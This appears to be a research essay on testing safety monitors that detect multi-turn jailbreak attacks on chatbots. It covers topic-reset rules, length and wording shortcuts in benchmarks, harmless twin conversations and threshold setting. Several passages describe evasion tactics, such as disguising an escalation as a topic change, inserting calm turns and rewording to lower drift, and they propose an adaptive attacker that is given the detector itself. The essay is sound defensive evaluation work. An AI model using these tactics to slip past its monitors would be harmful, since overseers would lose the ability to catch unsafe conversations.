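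Suppose that without a reset, the monitor flags 2% of harmless chats and catches 80% of attacks. With half carry-over at the same threshold, it flags 1% and catches 70%. If the no-reset monitor still catches 75% of attacks when its threshold is raised until it also flags 1% of harmless chats, half carry-over is the worse rule, even though it halved the false alarms.

The results for the two sets of attacks should stay separate. An attacker can choose which kind to use, so the lower detection rate matters more than the average.

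The time until the alarm is hard to measure well. In *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) present a monitor that predicts whether a conversation will turn unsafe in the next few turns. They count the turns between the alarm and the first harmful answer, which is more useful than counting from the start of the conversation. But their average includes only the attacks that the monitor caught in time.

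Averaging lead time over only the attacks a monitor catches could make a reset look faster than it is. If a monitor without a reset catches one attack four turns early and another one turn early, its average lead is 2.5 turns. If a full reset makes it miss the second attack, the average rises to 4. Comparing lead times only on attacks that every rule caught in time avoids this problem.

### When turn count gives the answer away

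A monitor can score perfectly on a badly built test by counting turns. In the CoSafe data that Mishra and colleagues used, all 750 escalation attacks have three user turns and all 1,050 comparison conversations have one. Turn count alone separates them with an AUROC of 1.0, the same score that drift achieves.

Many of the comparison conversations are themselves direct attacks. GPT-4o mini, which judged the transcripts by reading them, reached an AUROC of only 0.659, the worst score of the methods that used all the available evidence. It was the most sensible judge in the test, but it presumably scored low because it rated the direct attacks as dangerous too. Mishra and colleagues recognized the problem and moved their main claims to other data. When they matched the lengths, their combined score fell to 0.083.

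Hiding the number of turns from the monitor doesn't stop it from relying on conversation length. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks and tried to predict which would succeed from how the meaning of each conversation shifted from turn to turn. They used no harmless chats. Their classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991, but failed attacks ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. When the researchers removed turn count from the inputs, the AUROC stayed at 0.991 because the classifiers used path length instead, which adds up the shifts in meaning and so grows with every turn.

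Accuracy fell only when Ozmen and Majumdar made the conversations equally long. Cutting them all to six turns left 2,926 attacks and an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.70. Some of that drop may instead have occurred because the successful attacks that remained were the slow ones, which may resemble failed attacks more closely. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without equal lengths.

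The same problem could easily affect a test of resets, because harmless conversations with several topics tend to be longer than those with one. Lin and colleagues' monitor had a false-positive rate of 5.3% in conversations of up to three turns and 19.3% in those of eight or more. So a reset might appear to fix a problem with topic changes when it had only limited the effect of length. All four sets need the same mix of lengths, and the random resets provide a second check on this.

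### When the wording gives it away

A learned monitor may recognize the sentences that a test generator reuses. Mishra and colleagues built the first version of their benchmark from 75 templates, and one user message appeared 200 times. They then had GPT-4o mini write eight paraphrases of each template, rebuilt the benchmark and repeated the training and testing. Their small neural network's AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks, its false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 42.5%.

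The network did worse even though its new training data also contained paraphrases. On attacks that split a forbidden request into fragments, its AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.417, below chance.

Memorized sentences may not explain the whole drop. AUROC rose from 0.881 to 0.931 in a version without the component that discourages the network from using conversation length, and it stayed at 0.919 in a version trained to ignore the type of attack. Still, an AUROC that depends this much on the wording is poor evidence about real users.

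If most of the invented topic changes in a reset test begin with "by the way", the topic-shift detector may learn that phrase and miss a user who just starts asking about taxes. The topic changes should therefore come from many writers or models, and no template should appear in both the training and the test data.

### Harmless twins

A harmless twin is a conversation that closely resembles an attack but has a safe aim, so a monitor can't succeed just by recognizing a sensitive subject. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) built twins in two ways for MTAG-Bench, a set of 4,167 conversations for locating the messages that lead to an unsafe answer.

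In one method, a model writes each user message after reading the chatbot's last reply, so the attack can adapt to a refusal. Each attack's safe twin has the same scenario and opening, then continues towards a safe goal. In the other method, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 write all the user messages for both conversations in advance, with the same scenario and number of user turns. A separate model judges the chatbot's answers without being told which conversations form a pair. The researchers also keep each pair in the same part of the data, so that a monitor isn't trained on one twin and tested on the other.

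Lin and colleagues turn finished attacks into harmless conversations. One model identifies the turns that help an attack succeed, and another rewrites them for a safe purpose while keeping the subject, terminology and number of turns. A final check confirms that the result is harmless. In one pair of conversations, both users spend four turns on protecting vehicles from theft. The attacker then asks about the gaps between the protections, while the other user asks how to strengthen those protections.

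Neither paper describes a set of harmless conversations with real changes of subject. MTAG-Bench covers many subjects, but the twins share a scenario. Lin and colleagues forbid topic drift in their instructions for lengthening a conversation. This suits their purpose, but the harmless conversations they constructed therefore give their monitor few examples of a user who moves from roses to taxes.

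The same methods could produce the missing set. An experimenter could take an attack that spans several subjects, keep the order of the subjects and the number of turns, and rewrite the turns that serve the harmful aim so that they no longer do. Mishra and colleagues' context-stuffing twins come close, but the attacks they match contain only one harmful request.

People also need to check the labels. Two annotators reviewed the 182 conversations in the MTAG-Bench test set that the automatic process had labeled unsafe. Both judged the outcome at least partly unsafe in 117 of them. Neither did in 48, so a monitor that raised no alarm on those 48 may have been correct.

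It is also hard to decide whether "harmless" describes the user or the outcome. In the vehicle example, the user in one conversation ends by asking for a method of acting "without being caught". Lin and colleagues count that conversation as harmless because the chatbot refuses and no unsafe answer follows. An alarm there would count as false, although most operators would probably want one. A test of resets should record the user's aim and the model's answer separately, since a reset can discard evidence of either.

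### Attackers who know the rule

Testing a reset rule with attacks designed without knowledge of it would make the rule look safer than it is. Someone designing an ordinary escalation attack has no reason to imitate a topic change, so the attack would trigger a reset only by accident.

A detector's results can depend heavily on the type of attack, even when nobody has tried to defeat it. Sheta and colleagues tested how well a detector separated attacks from 2,000 harmless chats. With a window of three user messages, its AUROC was 0.761 for attacks written by people and 0.305 for successful Crescendo attacks. They did not test an attacker who deliberately lowers the detector's score.

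Mishra and colleagues propose rewording messages to reduce drift and hiding names in the model's replies, in addition to inserting harmless turns into existing attacks. These changes target their own three signals. A test of resets would also need attacks on the topic-shift detector.

The experimenter could give an attacking model the reset rule, the alarm threshold and a copy of the detector. Before each message, the model would draft several versions and choose one that looks low in risk, counts as a new topic and still builds on the earlier answers. It should also be free to switch to an unrelated topic and then return to the original one.

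Testers should run an equally determined attacker against the monitor without a reset, allowing the same number of attempts and turns. Otherwise, the test would compare a reset under its worst conditions with no reset under easy ones. With no reset to exploit, the attacker might add calm turns to lower the monitor's score.

Attacks that try to trigger a reset have to be run live, because the attacker must respond to the model's answers. An attack should count as successful only if the model gives a harmful answer before the alarm goes off, since a disguise that triggers a reset may also disrupt the attack's progress toward that answer. A separate test on saved transcripts is still useful, because every rule then receives the same text.

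Failed runs can distort the results too. In Sheta and colleagues' experiment, 51 of 200 Crescendo runs crashed when the attacker's prompt became too long, leaving a single message that contained the original harmful request. Including these runs raised the AUROC for scoring messages one at a time from 0.502 to 0.586, because an openly harmful request is easier to detect. The researchers rightly based their conclusions on the other 149 runs.

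### Setting thresholds on ordinary chats

The alarm threshold should be set on ordinary chats, because one set on test conversations can be badly wrong. Sheta and colleagues set a threshold on tidy synthetic chats, and it flagged about nine in ten real ones. With a different language model, Qwen2.5-7B, the same threshold flagged between 39% and 83% of the real chats, depending on how much of the conversation the detector scored at once. A monitor that reads a model's internal signals therefore needs a new threshold for each model.

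Hard twins test whether a monitor can tell similar conversations apart, but ordinary chats are also needed to measure how often it would disturb ordinary users. Subramanian and colleagues' detector flagged 5.5% of the harmless conversations in the main test set but 20.4% of 587 harmless conversations written to be difficult.

Mishra and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold to limit false alarms on ordinary chats, and tried this with 1,000 ShareGPT conversations. The version of their network trained to ignore the type of attack flagged every one of these chats at a threshold of 0.476, the value set on the benchmark. At 0.492, it flagged none of them and reportedly caught every attack in the benchmark's test set.

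That result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers chose the higher threshold using the same 1,000 chats on which they report no false alarms. Those chats' scores also all fell within a range of 0.016, so a small change in the scores could bring all the alarms back. And the paper reports that 90% of attacks were caught at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one, which is impossible on the same test set because raising a threshold can't catch more attacks.

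A better method is to set each rule's threshold on one batch of ordinary chats and measure its false-positive rate on another. The second batch has to be large, because even with no false alarms in 1,000 new chats, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, that rate would produce about 30 false alarms for each attack caught, even if the monitor caught every attack.

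These batches should keep the natural mix of lengths and topic changes, unlike the four matched sets. People would then mark the topic changes in every chat that any rule flagged and in a random sample of the rest. That would give separate false-positive rates for chats with and without a topic change, and nobody would have to read every chat.
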